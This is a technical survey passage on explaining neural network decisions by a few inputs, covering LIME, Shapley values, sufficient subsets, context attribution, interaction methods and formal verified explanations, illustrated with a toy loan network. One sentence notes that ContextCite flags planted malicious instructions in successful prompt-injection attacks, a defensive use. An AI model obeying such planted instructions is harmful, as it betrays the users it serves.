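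Small explanations were less reliable on harder images. On ImageNet, almost one in five failed to preserve the decision, even though the replacements stayed close to the original image. The explanations for text were reliable but long. Those with random words contained close to half of the input in both results, and they may not reflect much careful selection. On handwritten digits, Bassan and colleagues found that the explanation stays at an arbitrary half of the input when the penalty on size is close to zero.

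A truly sufficient selection could not encode the network's decision, because the selected values alone would determine the decision and the choice of inputs would add no information. Replacing the unselected inputs during training only approximates this condition. A missing-word token, for example, reveals which positions the network selected. When the other pixels were replaced with random values, about five pixels were enough to preserve the decision on a digit 99.1% of the time. But real images of other digits could contain the same five values, and an accurate network would have to classify those images differently.

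## Explaining an unrestricted network by a few of its inputs

An auditor usually receives a finished network, and a bank may not want to replace one that predicts well. The methods below keep the network and all its inputs, and shorten only the explanation. Most of them hide or alter some inputs and record how the output changes. An input missing from the explanation can still affect the decision, so the main test of each method is whether its short list of inputs is faithful, meaning that it matches what the network computes.

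### LIME, step by step

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, introduced LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations). It fits a surrogate, a simple model that imitates the network near one case. For a text, it works like this:

1. **Perturb.** Make thousands of copies of the text and delete a random selection of words from each. For an image, divide the picture into patches of similar pixels and grey out a random selection of patches.
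2. **Query.** Run the network on every copy and record the output.
3. **Weight by closeness.** Give each copy the weight exp(−D²/σ²), where D is its distance from the original and σ controls how quickly the weight falls.
4. **Fit a short linear model.** Use the lasso to choose K words, then set their coefficients to minimise the sum of weight × (network's output − surrogate's output)².

The user chooses K. LIME has to run the network many times but doesn't need access to its weights. In 2016, explaining one prediction of a large random forest from 5,000 copies took less than three seconds on a laptop, and explaining one from the image classifier Inception took about ten minutes.

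### The loan network in two terms

For the loan network, we can try all sixteen cases. If each counts equally, the best linear fit to the score is

score ≈ 1.5x1 − 1.5x2 + 0.75x3 − 0.75x4

Each coefficient is the average score when that input is 1 minus the average when it is 0. For the postcode, those averages are −0.375 and 0.375. The surrogate is never wrong by more than half a point, and it accounts for 94% of the variation in the score. Its coefficients are proportional to the points on the scorecard that reproduced all sixteen decisions.

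If K is 2, only 1.5x1 − 1.5x2 remains. This accounts for 75% of the variation and, with the network's cut-off of 1, gives the right decision for 14 of the 16 applicants. Many people would accept that as a good explanation, but it omits the postcode, so an auditor looking for a forbidden input would find nothing wrong. Changing the postcode alone would reverse the decision for four of the 16 applicants.

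Weighting the copies by closeness doesn't solve this. Suppose each changed input divides a copy's weight by three. Around the refused applicant (0,0,1,1), the coefficients become 1.75, −1.75, 0.81 and −0.81, so the two-term explanation still consists of income and missed payment. The explanation therefore includes the absence of a missed payment, which counted in the applicant's favour, and leaves out the postcode, which was enough to cause the refusal.

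The weights do help with the approved applicant (1,0,0,1). This applicant's score is the same in either postcode, so the postcode's coefficient should be zero, and the weights move it from −0.75 to −0.44. A narrower neighbourhood would move it closer to zero.

The surrogate correctly shows that income and payment record move the score most. But an input with a smaller effect can still decide a borderline case, and shortening a list ranked by size of effect removes such inputs first.

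### How well LIME works

Ribeiro and colleagues tested LIME on models that used at most ten words of any product review, so they knew which words a correct explanation would include. LIME's ten-word explanations recovered over 90% of the words these models used. That is a good result, but ten words were enough to hold every correct word. The test doesn't show how well a ten-word explanation works for a network that uses hundreds of words.

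LIME also exposed a bad classifier that sorted online posts into "Christianity" and "atheism" with 94% accuracy on held-out posts. The explanation of one decision included words such as "Posting" and "Host" from the message headers. "Posting" occurred in 22% of the training examples, 99% of them in the atheism class. Accuracy fell to 57.3% on newly collected websites about the two subjects.

In another test, Ribeiro and colleagues deliberately trained a classifier to tell wolves from huskies by the snow in the background. Ten of 27 students trusted it after seeing its predictions, and three still did after seeing LIME's explanations. The same students answered both times and there was no comparison group, so some may have become more suspicious only because they were asked again.

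Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledge two limits. Greying out patches cannot explain why a model calls sepia-toned pictures "retro", because the tone is in every patch. And if the network is strongly nonlinear even close to the case, no linear surrogate will be faithful. They suggest measuring the surrogate's error on the perturbed copies and showing it to the user. *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) adds that the fitting introduces uncertainty. For instance, the copies are random, so two runs on the same case can produce different lists.

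### Shapley values, cut to the top few

Shapley values come from game theory and divide the credit for an output among all the inputs. The calculation reveals an applicant's inputs one at a time and, at each step, averages the score over the possible values of those still hidden. An input's Shapley value is the change in that average when it is revealed, averaged over all possible orders. The best-known version is SHAP, which Scott Lundberg and Su-In Lee introduced in 2017.

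Here are the values for the refused applicant (0,0,1,1), compared with the average of all sixteen cases:

| Input | Shapley value |
|---|---|
| Low income | −0.88 |
| No missed payment | +0.88 |
| Long employment | +0.42 |
| Home inside the postcode | −0.42 |

The values add up to the applicant's score minus the average score (here 0 − 0), a property called completeness. The definition does not keep the list short, since every input that matters in some combination can receive a share. With 500 inputs a reader could face 500 numbers, so in practice people look at the largest few.

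The same four Shapley values can give a misleading explanation or a useful one, depending on how the lender shortens the list, and the Shapley method does not determine that choice. The two largest values here are for low income and no missed payment, which cancel each other out and leave the refusal unexplained. If the lender listed only the factors that lowered the score, it would give income and postcode instead. Changing either of those alone would get this applicant the loan.

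### Sufficient input subsets

A different approach is to search directly for a few inputs that preserve the decision. Carter, Mueller and colleagues (2018), in *What made you do this?*, define a *sufficient input subset* as a minimal set S for which

f(x_S) ≥ τ

Here f is the network's output, τ is the threshold for the decision, and x_S is the case with every input outside S replaced by its average value in the data. They find such sets by backward selection:

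1. Hide each remaining input in turn and run the network. Permanently hide the one whose loss lowers the output least.
2. Repeat until everything is hidden, and note the order.
3. Reveal the inputs again in reverse order until the output reaches τ. The revealed inputs form the subset.
4. Hide that subset for good and look for another, until the remaining inputs no longer support the decision.

The first search takes about p²/2 runs for p inputs, or half a million for 1,000 inputs.

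For the loan applicant with every advantage, (1,0,1,0), the procedure finds three separate subsets. Each hidden input has the value 0.5, its average over the sixteen cases, and τ is 1.

| Subset | Score with the other inputs at 0.5 | Approvals among all applicants with these values |
|---|---|---|
| High income | 1 | 5 of 8 |
| No missed payment | 1 | 5 of 8 |
| Long employment and a home outside the postcode | 1 | 3 of 4 |

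This is easy to read and, unlike LIME's two terms, includes the postcode. But each subset is sufficient only when the other inputs are average. The bank still refuses three of the eight possible applicants with a high income. It is harder to guarantee the decision for all values of the other inputs, and doing so requires proofs.

Carter and colleagues also tested LIME and other methods on beer reviews, keeping only as many of each method's top-ranked words as their own subset contained. The network's output on these words often fell far below the threshold. The other methods needed considerably longer lists than the sufficient subsets to preserve the decision. This comparison favours Carter and colleagues' method because it searches directly for small subsets that keep the output above the threshold.

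Their test on DNA is more independent because it compares the explanations with binding patterns already known to biologists. It used 422 networks, each trained to predict where a certain protein binds. The sufficient subsets matched the known patterns more closely than the other methods' selections did. In the text and image experiments, however, subsets from one network were usually not sufficient for another network trained on the same task. The subsets therefore describe a particular network, and a reader shouldn't take them as facts about beer or handwriting.

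### Hidden inputs that the network has never encountered

The scores in the last table come from cases that can't exist, since no applicant has half a missed payment. Text has the same problem, because a sentence with most of its words masked is unlike anything in ordinary training data.

Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021), in *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*, give a simple example of why this matters. Suppose a network learns to classify single words as positive or negative, and someone measures a word's importance by replacing it with a mask token and checking how the output changes. That token never appeared in training, so the network's output for it depends largely on the network's random starting weights and settings. The word's measured importance therefore depends on them too, although people expect it to reflect what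 the network learned from the data.

Hase and colleagues compared five ways of hiding words:

- deleting them
- replacing them with a mask token
- replacing their internal codes with zeros
- making the network's attention skip them
- averaging over plausible replacements from a language model

The mask token and the attention method disturbed ordinary networks least. In one comparison, replacing words with zeros lowered accuracy by up to 10 percentage points more than replacing the same words with the mask token. Someone who used zeros would have attributed this extra loss to the missing words.

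Their remedy is to add a second copy of each example to the training data, with a random half or more of its words hidden. This lowered accuracy on normal text by only 0.7 points on average and raised accuracy on text with hidden words by up to 22.9 points. Jethani and colleagues trained a separate evaluator for a similar reason, but here the network that makes the decision learns to handle missing words itself. The remedy requires retraining, so an auditor who can only query a finished network cannot use it.

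Explanations of the retrained networks looked worse. On a task about pairs of sentences, the best search method found words that preserved all of an ordinary network's confidence, but on retrained networks, keeping only the selected words lowered confidence by 14 points. Hase and colleagues think an ordinary network behaves so erratically on masked text that a search can easily find words that push its confidence to an extreme. A high sufficiency score may therefore partly reflect this erratic behaviour.

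Hase and colleagues also let each explanation method run the network the same number of times, typically 1,000. Random search, which tries random sets of words and keeps the best one, beat LIME on sufficiency in 9 of 10 comparisons. LIME did better in 7 of 10 at finding words whose removal lowers confidence. Random search had the advantage of optimising the score directly, but someone who wants a sufficient set is probably still better off searching for one than taking the top words from LIME's ranking. The researchers' own method, which improves ten random sets step by step, was the only one that consistently beat random search.

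### Confident decisions from 5% of an image

Even when a selection is faithful, it may mean nothing to a person. Carter, Jain and colleagues (2020), in *Overinterpretation reveals image classification model pathologies*, applied backward selection to networks that sort the small CIFAR-10 photographs into ten classes. They kept 5% of each image, about 51 of 1,024 pixels, and set the rest to zero. The networks had trained only on full images:

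| Network | Accuracy on full images | On the selected 5% | On a random 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet20 | 92.5% | 92.5% | 10.0% |
| ResNet18 | 95.2% | 94.8% | 10.1% |
| VGG16 | 93.7% | 93.3% | 10.0% |

Four people shown such selections classified 19.2% of them correctly, where guessing would give 10%. The networks were on average slightly more confident about the selected pixels than about the whole picture. On the larger ImageNet photographs, a network needed about 9% of an image to reach 90% confidence. The pixels were often in the background, showing mainly the edge of the plate and the table for a pizza, and sky for a traffic light.

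Carter and colleagues call this overinterpretation, and argue that the data sets contain real statistical patterns that people can't see. Their evidence is that new networks trained only on the selected pixels reached 92.5% to 95.0% accuracy. The selection procedure weakens this evidence, because it had access to the whole image and to the first network's decision. The positions of the selected pixels may therefore reveal the class, as with the digits that L2X identified from a single pixel. Random positions can't reveal the class, and networks trained on a random 5% of pixels reached 50% to 54%. So scattered pixels do contain far more information than people can use, but it isn't clear how much of the remaining 40 points comes from the pixels' values rather than their positions.

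The selections also depended on the network. A ResNet18 classified only 25.8% of another ResNet18's selections correctly, although both were trained on the same full images.

The result is a reason to be wary of preferring the shortest explanation. Misclassified images had smaller sufficient subsets than correctly classified ones. Hiding a random fifth of the pixels during both training and use made the subsets larger. It lowered ResNet18's accuracy on ordinary photographs from 95.2% to 94.2%, but raised its accuracy on blurred or otherwise corrupted photographs from 75.1% to 80.4%. For these networks, a method that always highlighted the object in the middle of the picture would give wrong explanations, even though they would look more convincing.

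### Which sentences led to an answer

A language model often answers from a context, such as news articles retrieved by a search. Researchers usually treat each sentence of the context as one input. *Context attribution* means finding the sentences that led to a given answer.

*ContextCite* (Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues, 2024) adapts LIME's approach. It removes a random selection of sentences from the context, computes the probability p that the model would still give its original answer, and repeats this, typically 32 to 256 times. A lasso then fits log(p/(1 − p)) as the sum of the weights of the sentences present. Each removal pattern counts equally, as in the unweighted loan example. For a question about the weather in Antarctica, two of the 98 sentences in the context accounted for most of the answer, based on 32 runs.

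A fit can use fewer runs than unknowns only because most sentences don't matter. Removing one sentence at a time instead would take 98 runs. It can also miss a fact that appears in two sentences, because removing either one alone may change nothing.

The sentences that *cause* an answer may not *support* it. If the model misreads a sentence, ContextCite should find that sentence, while a method that looks for supporting evidence may find nothing. A chatbot's citations are usually meant to be supporting evidence, so they don't show what the model used.

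*How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows* (2026) describes two standard tests of such attributions. One removes the k highest-ranked sentences and measures how far the probability of the answer falls. The other checks whether the scores predict the effect of removing other sets of sentences. With 32 runs, ContextCite matched or beat several alternatives, including removing one sentence at a time and using the model's attention weights. Attention weights did almost as well as ContextCite on one model but poorly on another. ContextCite also ranked a planted malicious instruction as the most influential sentence in over 95% of successful attacks. Finding such instructions is a practical use for which the top-ranked sentence is enough.

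Long conversations are harder to explain with a few inputs. *Tokengeist* (2026) applied ContextCite to conversations with a median of 77 sentences, using 64 runs. The lasso returned only a few sentences and missed many earlier ones that had contributed indirectly. Tracing each source back to its own sources raised the share of correct sources found from 41.6% to 85.7% on one model. A short list can correctly identify the direct sources of an output but omit the earlier sentences that the information came from.

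A model may also be able to answer without the context. *Probing for Knowledge Attribution in Large Language Models* (2026) found that when memory and context were each enough to answer, models used the context in 87.1% of cases. In the remaining cases, removing sentences from the context should have little effect, and the correct explanation would list no sentences.

Much of the newer work is about reducing the number of runs. In *Context Attribution with Multi-Armed Bandit Optimization*, Pan, Murugesan and colleagues (2025) use earlier results to choose which sentences to test next. Their method needed up to 30% fewer runs to produce attributions of equal or better quality. *Sketching Language Models for Context Attribution* (2026) studies how many runs are enough to provably approximate the effect of removing each sentence, assuming the model's behaviour is stable.

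### Combinations of words and sentences

A list of separate inputs can't show that two of them work together. *SPEX* (Kang, Butler and colleagues, 2025) gives the example "Her acting never fails to impress". Methods that score single words rate both "never" and "fails" as positive, which is misleading about "fails" because the positive meaning comes from the two words together.

SPEX writes the output as a sum over combinations of inputs. To do this for the loan network, let s be 1 for yes and −1 for no:

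score = ¾s1 − ¾s2 + ⅜s3 − ⅜s4 + ⅛(s1s3 + s1s4 − s2s3 − s2s4 + s1s2s3 − s1s2s4)

The first four terms are the earlier linear surrogate, and the six combinations account for the 6% of the variation that it misses. Four inputs allow sixteen terms, but 1,000 inputs allow 2¹⁰⁰⁰, which is too many to compute. SPEX assumes that only a few are large. It uses an error-correcting code, the technique that lets a receiver reconstruct a message from a noisy signal, to choose which inputs to mask. It then reconstructs the large terms from the outputs.

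SPEX works for about 1,000 inputs, while earlier methods for combinations stopped at about 20. Its predictions of the effects of masking inputs were up to 20% better than those of methods that score each input separately. In one question-answering example with 128 sentences, its top combination of three sentences was the same three that human annotators had marked as necessary. *Not All Interpretation Methods Are Created Equal* (2026) points out that such annotations list words without marking which ones combine, while SPEX outputs combinations, so agreement doesn't confirm that the model combined the information in the way SPEX describes. It also notes that only a handful of data sets have been used for testing.

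Kang and colleagues also used SPEX to explain a wrong answer. In a variant of the trolley problem, the trolley is heading *away* from the five people, so there is no reason to pull the lever. GPT-4o mini, a small model from 2024, got this wrong 92.1% of the time. SHAP gave the largest negative scores to the two occurrences of "trolley". SPEX gave a negative score to the combination of both occurrences with "pulling" and "lever", which suggests that the familiar wording triggered the answer to the original puzzle. This explanation is plausible, but it rests on a single example.

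SPEX needs about 20,000 model runs for 100 inputs. Butler, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *ProxySPEX*, cut this to about a tenth. They noticed that when a large combination of inputs matters, its smaller parts usually matter too. Decision trees learn this pattern well, so ProxySPEX trains a collection of trees to imitate the model on masked inputs and extracts the combinations from them. ProxySPEX was 15% to 25% more faithful to the model than a lasso on single inputs.

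About 200 terms were enough to match the trees' fidelity. That is very few compared with the number of possible combinations, but too many for a short explanation. Butler and colleagues also report that SHAP values predicted the effect of masking with an R² below zero, which is worse than always predicting the average. A lasso did much better, as expected, since it was fitted to make exactly this prediction.

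### A proof that some attributions can be uninformative

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, proved that certain attribution methods can't be used to reliably answer simple questions about a network, even when the full list of inputs is kept. The theorem covers methods that satisfy both completeness and *linearity*. Linearity means that if the model is a sum of separate curves, one per input, each input's attribution depends only on its own curve. SHAP has both properties, and so does Integrated Gradients, which adds up a network's slopes along a path from a reference case to the actual one. The theorem does not cover LIME.

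Suppose a model whose only input is income gives an applicant with an income of 50 a score of 0.6 and a reference applicant with an income of 0 a score of 0.2. Any complete method must attribute the difference of 0.4 to income. But the score could rise in a straight line through both points and beyond, or it could climb to 0.7 at an income of 40 and then fall. The attribution is 0.4 in both cases, even though earning a little more would raise the applicant's score in the first and lower it in the second.

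The general theorem concerns a user who has only the attributions and must decide whether a network behaves in way A or way B near a given case. Way A might be "the output rises with this input" and way B "the output falls". Let specificity be the lowest probability of a correct answer among networks that behave in way A, and sensitivity the same for way B. Then

specificity + sensitivity ≤ 1

Tossing a coin achieves 1 without any attributions. The theorem has two assumptions:

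- The input varies continuously around the case, and the reference data include some values outside the neighbourhood in question. Bilodeau and colleagues say that the result extends to inputs with more than a few separate values. It doesn't directly cover the yes/no inputs of the loan network.
- The set of possible models is rich enough to contain networks that behave as specified near the case and follow simple bent lines elsewhere. ReLU networks of reasonable size qualify. Linear models don't, and for them most attribution methods give the right answer.

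This is a worst-case result. Attributions might be more reliable for trained networks than for the ones in the proof, so Bilodeau and colleagues also ran experiments with five tabular and three image data sets. They tested whether attributions show if the output is sensitive to an input at all, and in which direction the input moves it. SHAP and Integrated Gradients were close to guessing in almost every experiment. Plain slopes and LIME sometimes did much better on tabular data, but on images every method was close to guessing.

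*Sum-of-Parts* (2023) proves that attributions to single inputs fail even for very simple functions with one group of correlated inputs, but that attributions to whole groups can succeed. This is another reason to consider combinations of inputs, as SPEX does.

Bilodeau and colleagues don't conclude that explanation is hopeless. They recommend stating the exact question and then testing it directly by running the network. To find out whether small changes to an input matter, try random values nearby and check whether the output moves by more than ε. If the output can't change faster than L times the input, n runs within a distance δ never raise a false alarm, and they detect a real effect with probability

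1 − (1 − 2ε/(Lδ))ⁿ

With L = 1, δ = 0.05 and ε = 0.01, five runs detect an effect 92% of the time. The two-run postcode check on the refused loan applicant was a direct test of this kind.

The number of runs needed rises quickly when the question involves several inputs at once. For ten pixels that might contain a watermark, Bilodeau and colleagues estimate about 20,000 runs for the same changes and over 90% sensitivity. Someone also has to know a value for L and already suspect the watermark.

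## Proving that a few inputs fix the decision

Random tests of a network can miss the one variation of a case that changes its decision. Sufficient reasons, which fix the decision whatever the other inputs are, rule that out. If M(x) is the decision in case x, a set S of inputs is a sufficient reason when

M(x′) = M(x) for every possible case x′ with x′_S = x_S

Barceló and colleagues give the example of a journal whose software rejects a paper because it has more than 10 pages and a font smaller than 11 points. If these two features are a sufficient reason, the software would have rejected the paper whatever its other features, so the author knows that better content would not have helped.

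A sufficient reason must meet a stricter test than the sufficient input subsets in the previous section, which only had to preserve the decision when the other inputs were average. High income alone passed that weaker test for the loan applicant with every advantage, but it is not a sufficient reason.

The full list of inputs is always sufficient, so a sufficient reason is useful only if it is short. A sufficient reason is *irreducible* if removing any one input makes it insufficient, and *shortest* if no other sufficient reason has fewer inputs. Most papers call these by the confusingly similar names "minimal" and "minimum". They also call sufficient reasons "abductive explanations" and irreducible ones "prime implicants".

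### Three reasons for one approval

The applicant with every advantage, (1,0,1,0), has three irreducible reasons for approval:

| Irreducible reason | Possible applicants with these values, all approved |
|---|---|
| High income, no missed payment | 4 |
| High income, long employment, home outside the postcode | 2 |
| No missed payment, long employment, home outside the postcode | 2 |

The scorecard that reproduced the network's decisions shows why. It gives two points each for income and payment record, one each for employment and postcode, and requires four. The three reasons are the combinations that total exactly four points.

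A simple way to find an irreducible reason is to start with all the inputs and try to remove each in turn. In this example, the result depends only on which input is removed first. If it is income or payment record, the other three inputs must all stay. If it is employment or postcode, the other of those two can also be removed, which leaves income and payment record. The method therefore finds a two-input reason in half of the 24 possible orders and a three-input reason in the rest.

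The shortest reason omits the postcode, and it is correct, because this applicant would get the loan at any address. But it gives no information about other applicants. Twelve of the sixteen decisions have a shortest reason without the postcode. In the other four, every sufficient reason includes it, because changing the postcode alone would reverse the decision. One of these four is the refusal of applicant (0,0,1,1), and its only irreducible reason is low income and a home inside the postcode. This reason explains the refusal better than LIME's two terms, which left out the postcode. Still, the other twelve files could each contain a correct reason without revealing that the network uses a forbidden input.

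### How hard it is to find a reason

Barceló and colleagues proved how difficult two questions are for models with yes/no inputs:

| Question | Linear model | Decision diagram | ReLU network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is this set of inputs sufficient? | fast | fast | coNP-complete |
| Is there a sufficient set of at most k inputs? | fast | NP-complete | Σ₂ᵖ-complete |

"Fast" means in polynomial time. The other entries have these meanings:

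- **NP-complete:** one good set is enough to prove that the answer is "yes", and a computer can check it quickly. Finding that set may mean searching through exponentially many.
- **coNP-complete:** one counterexample is enough to prove that the answer is "no". To prove "yes", a computer may have to rule out exponentially many cases.
- **Σ₂ᵖ-complete:** both difficulties occur together. The computer has to search through the sets, and each set it tries requires a coNP check. Even a machine that answered every NP question instantly would still face a hard search.

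The shortest reason is easy to find for a linear model because it always consists of the inputs that contribute most to the decision. On the scorecard, the two items worth two points reach the cut-off by themselves. Finding the shortest reason is NP-complete for decision trees, even though people often regard them as self-explanatory.

An irreducible reason takes much less computation to find. The search checks each input once, so an image of 28 by 28 pixels needs 784 checks, compared with 2⁷⁸⁴ possible sets of pixels. One pass is enough because an input that can't be dropped while more of the others are fixed can't be dropped later, when fewer are. Each check is fast for decision trees, which makes the whole search fast, but each check may be hard for neural networks.

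An auditor might prefer to ask whether the postcode belongs to *any* irreducible reason for a decision. According to *Feature Necessity & Relevancy in ML Classifier Explanations* (2022), this question is quick to answer for decision trees and is in Σ₂ᵖ for neural networks. Capdevielle and Cifuentes note that many inputs can qualify, as all four do for the applicant with every advantage, so the answer may be less useful than it sounds. Counting the reasons that contain an input would be more informative, but they prove that this is as hard as the hardest counting problems, even for decision trees.

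### Reasons with a few exceptions

A bank might accept a shorter reason that holds for nearly all applicants. Wäldchen, Macdonald and colleagues (2019), in *The Computational Complexity of Understanding Network Decisions*, call a set S δ-relevant if

P( M(y) = M(x), given that y_S = x_S ) ≥ δ

where every input outside S is yes or no with equal probability. For the applicant with every advantage, high income alone preserves the approval with probability 5/8. One input is therefore enough at δ = 0.6, while δ = 0.9 requires two.

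Tolerating exceptions makes the reasons shorter but harder to find. For any δ from ½ up to but not including 1, deciding whether a δ-relevant set of at most k inputs exists is NP^PP-complete. The NP part is again the search through the sets. The PP part is the check on each set. A single counterexample no longer rules a set out, so the check has to count the possible cases that agree and see whether there are enough. *A Rate-Distortion Framework for Explaining Neural Network Decisions* (2019) describes this class as presumably much harder than NP or PP alone. For decision trees the counting is easy, and *Efficient Explanations With Relevant Sets* (2021) shows that the problem is then in NP.

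Removing inputs one at a time also becomes unreliable, because fixing another input can lower the probability. For example, the approved applicant (0,0,1,0) has a low income. Half of all possible applicants with long employment get the loan, but only a quarter of those who also have a low income do.

In practice, a method can estimate the counts from random samples. Wäldchen and colleagues prove that the PP part becomes much easier if the method only has to distinguish sets that reach δ from sets that miss it by some margin. The search for a short set remains hard in the worst case. Unless P equals NP, no fast method can guarantee a set within a factor of d^(1−α) of the shortest, for any α above zero, where d is the number of inputs. With 1,000 inputs and α = 0.1, the factor is about 500, so a method within that limit could return all 1,000 inputs when two would be enough. The probabilities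 assume that inputs behave like independent coin tosses, which real incomes and payment records do not.

### Asking a verifier

A neural network verifier is a program that tries to prove that no permitted change to the inputs can alter the decision. The simplest kind calculates with ranges. Fix a high income and no missed payment in the loan network, and let employment and postcode take any value from 0 to 1:

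h1 = max(0, 1 + x3 − 0), which lies between 1 and 2

h2 = max(0, 0 + x4 − 1), which is always 0

score = h1 − h2, which lies between 1 and 2

The score never falls below 1, so the network always approves. One calculation covers all four applicants, and with 30 free inputs it would cover a billion.

In larger networks the ranges often become too wide, because the calculation combines extreme values of different units that can't occur together. A failed proof then doesn't show whether the inputs fix the decision. More exact verifiers split the problem according to whether a ReLU is on or off and examine each part. This can take exponential time, so researchers set a time limit.

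Wu, Wu and Barrett (2022), in *VeriX*, use a verifier to remove inputs one at a time. Their program goes through the pixels of an image as follows:

1. Ask whether the decision can change if this pixel and all the pixels freed so far vary by up to ε, while the rest stay fixed.
2. If the verifier proves that it can't, free the pixel.
3. If the verifier finds an image that changes the decision, keep the pixel in the explanation and save that image.
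4. If time runs out, keep the pixel as well. The explanation remains sufficient but may be longer than necessary.

The saved images show which other answers each pixel in the explanation prevents. For example, an explanation of a handwritten "2" can include black background pixels because the network might classify the image as another digit if they were white.

The order in which inputs are tested matters here, as it did for the loan. Wu and colleagues first test the pixels that least affect the network's confidence. On handwritten digits, this gave explanations averaging 181 of 784 pixels, compared with 294 for a random order. Each explanation took about three minutes to compute, for a network with only 20 hidden units and 92% accuracy. On traffic signs, explanations averaged 357 pixels and took 14 minutes each.

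These lists are long, but they are proven to be sufficient. In *Explaining, Fast and Slow*, Bassan, Elboher and colleagues (2025) checked subsets chosen by two sampling methods, including Carter and colleagues' search, and found that at most 25% were sufficient on each of three data sets.

### Making the proofs faster

Bassan and colleagues speed up the checks by shrinking the network. They merge units that behave alike and replace their outputs with a range wide enough to contain all the original values. Any set of inputs that is sufficient for the small network is then provably sufficient for the original. If the proof fails, they look for a counterexample and test it on the original network. If the counterexample fails there, they restore some of the merged units and try again, starting with 10% of the units and adding 10 percentage points at each step.

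This cut the average time from 208 to 122 seconds on digits, from 31 to 20 minutes on small photographs, and from 6.5 to 2.8 hours on traffic signs. Given enough time, both methods reach the same explanation. With a 100-second limit on digits, the faster method had reduced the explanation to an average of 204 pixels, compared with 409 for the standard method.

Freeing many inputs at once also saves time, but they have to be tested together. In the loan network, the bank will approve the applicant with every advantage if any one of the four inputs varies, but may refuse if income and payment record both vary. VeriX+, the successor to VeriX described in *Efficiently Computing Compact Formal Explanations* (2024), tests inputs in batches and splits a batch when the proof fails. It still needs a good order for testing the inputs, which depends on knowing which ones matter, the very information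 the explanation is supposed to provide.

*FAME* (Boumazouza, Elsaleh and colleagues, 2026) avoids the need for an order by calculating the most that each input could push the output towards another decision. In the scorecard example, the applicant has six points and needs four, so there are two to spare. Employment and postcode could each lower the score by at most one point, so both can be left free to vary without changing the decision. Income could lower it by two, so freeing income alone would use up the whole margin. For a real network, FAME derives these maximum effects from straight-line bounds on the output, frees the inputs with the smallest effects first, and recalculates the bounds after each batch.

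On a convolutional network for digits, this left 122 inputs after 6 seconds. Adding VeriX+ to remove the last unnecessary ones gave 114 inputs in 34 seconds, compared with 160 inputs in 57 seconds for VeriX+ alone. Boumazouza and colleagues write that FAME consistently gives smaller explanations. On one of the four networks, however, the average rose from 313 to 333 inputs, though the time fell from 56 to 9 seconds. They also explained decisions of a small residual network, which has connections that skip layers, and believe these are the first formal explanations for an architecture this complex.

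### The largest networks so far

The largest network in these studies has about 230,000 ReLUs and 17.2 million parameters, little more than a quarter as many parameters as AlexNet. *Faster Verified Explanations for Neural Networks* (De Palma, Dolcetti and Urban, 2025) took it from research on training networks so that verifiers can prove them robust. An ordinary network of the same size would probably be harder to verify.

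The usual procedure fails at this size. It took four hours per digit and seven hours per small photograph, and the verifier never found an image that changed the decision. Every pixel in the explanations was kept because time had run out, so a reader couldn't tell the important pixels from the undecided ones.

De Palma and colleagues therefore sort the inputs into three groups: those proved not to matter, those for which the verifier found a changed decision, and unknowns. When the verifier tests the next input, it lets the unknowns vary too, which makes a changed decision easier to find. Their program also starts each search from the previous near miss. The time fell to 74 minutes for a digit and 109 minutes for a photograph. For digits, on average, the verifier found a changed decision for 207 pixels, and 249 remained unknown.

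Fixing both of these groups still guarantees the decision. But a changed decision doesn't prove that the pixel in question is indispensable, because the change may also depend on altering unknown pixels. In a small example by De Palma and colleagues, an input that the usual procedure had proved unimportant ended up in the group with changed decisions.

| Method | Network | Permitted change per pixel | Pixels in the explanation | Time per image |
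|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wu and colleagues | digits, 20 hidden units | 5% | 181 of 784 | 3 minutes |
| Bassan and colleagues | digits, 1,400 hidden units | 1% | 204 of 784 | stopped at 100 seconds |
| Boumazouza and colleagues, with VeriX+ | digits, convolutional | 5% | 114 of 784 | 34 seconds |
| De Palma and colleagues | digits, about 230,000 ReLUs | 25% | 457 of 784 | 74 minutes |

The results for the largest network are averages over only three images. The computers and the permitted changes also differed, so the table shows what is feasible but can't be used to rank the methods. These explanations are all too long to read as a list, though a reader can look at the pixels as a picture.

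### Which inputs count as possible

The original definition covers every possible input, which makes it extremely demanding for images. If 100 pixels of a "3" are fixed, the other 684 could contain random noise or the missing strokes of an "8". The fixed pixels are a sufficient reason only if the network gives the same classification for every such picture. Wu and colleagues consider this requirement neither necessary nor realistic, so VeriX and the later methods limit each change to ε.

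The explanation can depend entirely on the choice of ε. For one image of a "0", Wu and colleagues found that more pixels became irrelevant as they lowered ε from 100% to 5%. At 1% every pixel was irrelevant, because no change that small could alter the decision, so the explanation was empty. An empty explanation is useful evidence of robustness, but it gives no reason for the decision. They suggest colouring the pixels by the largest change each one tolerates, so that readers can compare several values of ε.

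A limit on how much each pixel can change also doesn't select realistic images, because it allows faint speckles that no camera would produce and excludes the same digit moved one pixel to the left. That move would turn some pixels along the digit's edge from black to white.

With tabular data, someone could list the combinations of inputs that actually occur. If nobody with a high income has ever missed a payment, high income alone guarantees approval, and the shortest reason shrinks from two inputs to one. But the explanation then omits the payment record, which the network still uses. The guarantee also fails once someone with a high income and a missed payment applies for a loan, because the network refuses three of the four possible applicants of this kind.

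### Explanations made of inequalities

A ReLU network also allows another kind of exact explanation. Each hidden unit is either on or off, and as long as none of them switches, the network is a weighted sum of its inputs. In *Causal Explanations from the Geometric Properties of ReLU Neural Networks*, Woods, Ryan and Alexander (2026) use inequalities to describe the region around a case within which no unit switches, add the conditions for the decision, and remove every inequality that follows from the others.

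For the applicant with every advantage, h1 is on and h2 is off, so the score is x1 + x3 − x2. Two inequalities remain:

x1 + x3 − x2 ≥ 1

x2 + x4 − x1 ≤ 0

Together, the inequalities describe all six applicants the bank approves, and they include the postcode. The shortest sufficient reason covers only four of the six but is easier to put into words. In a larger network, the inequalities would usually cover only a small part of the cases that lead to the same decision.

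Such an explanation gets longer as the network grows, because every hidden unit can add an inequality and every inequality can involve all the inputs. The digit network with 20 hidden units needs up to 29 inequalities (20 for the units and 9 for the comparisons with other digits), each with up to 784 weights. Woods and colleagues also consider listing the corners of the region. The number of corners needn't grow with the number of units, but even a box has 2ᵈ corners for d inputs, or about a million for 20 inputs.

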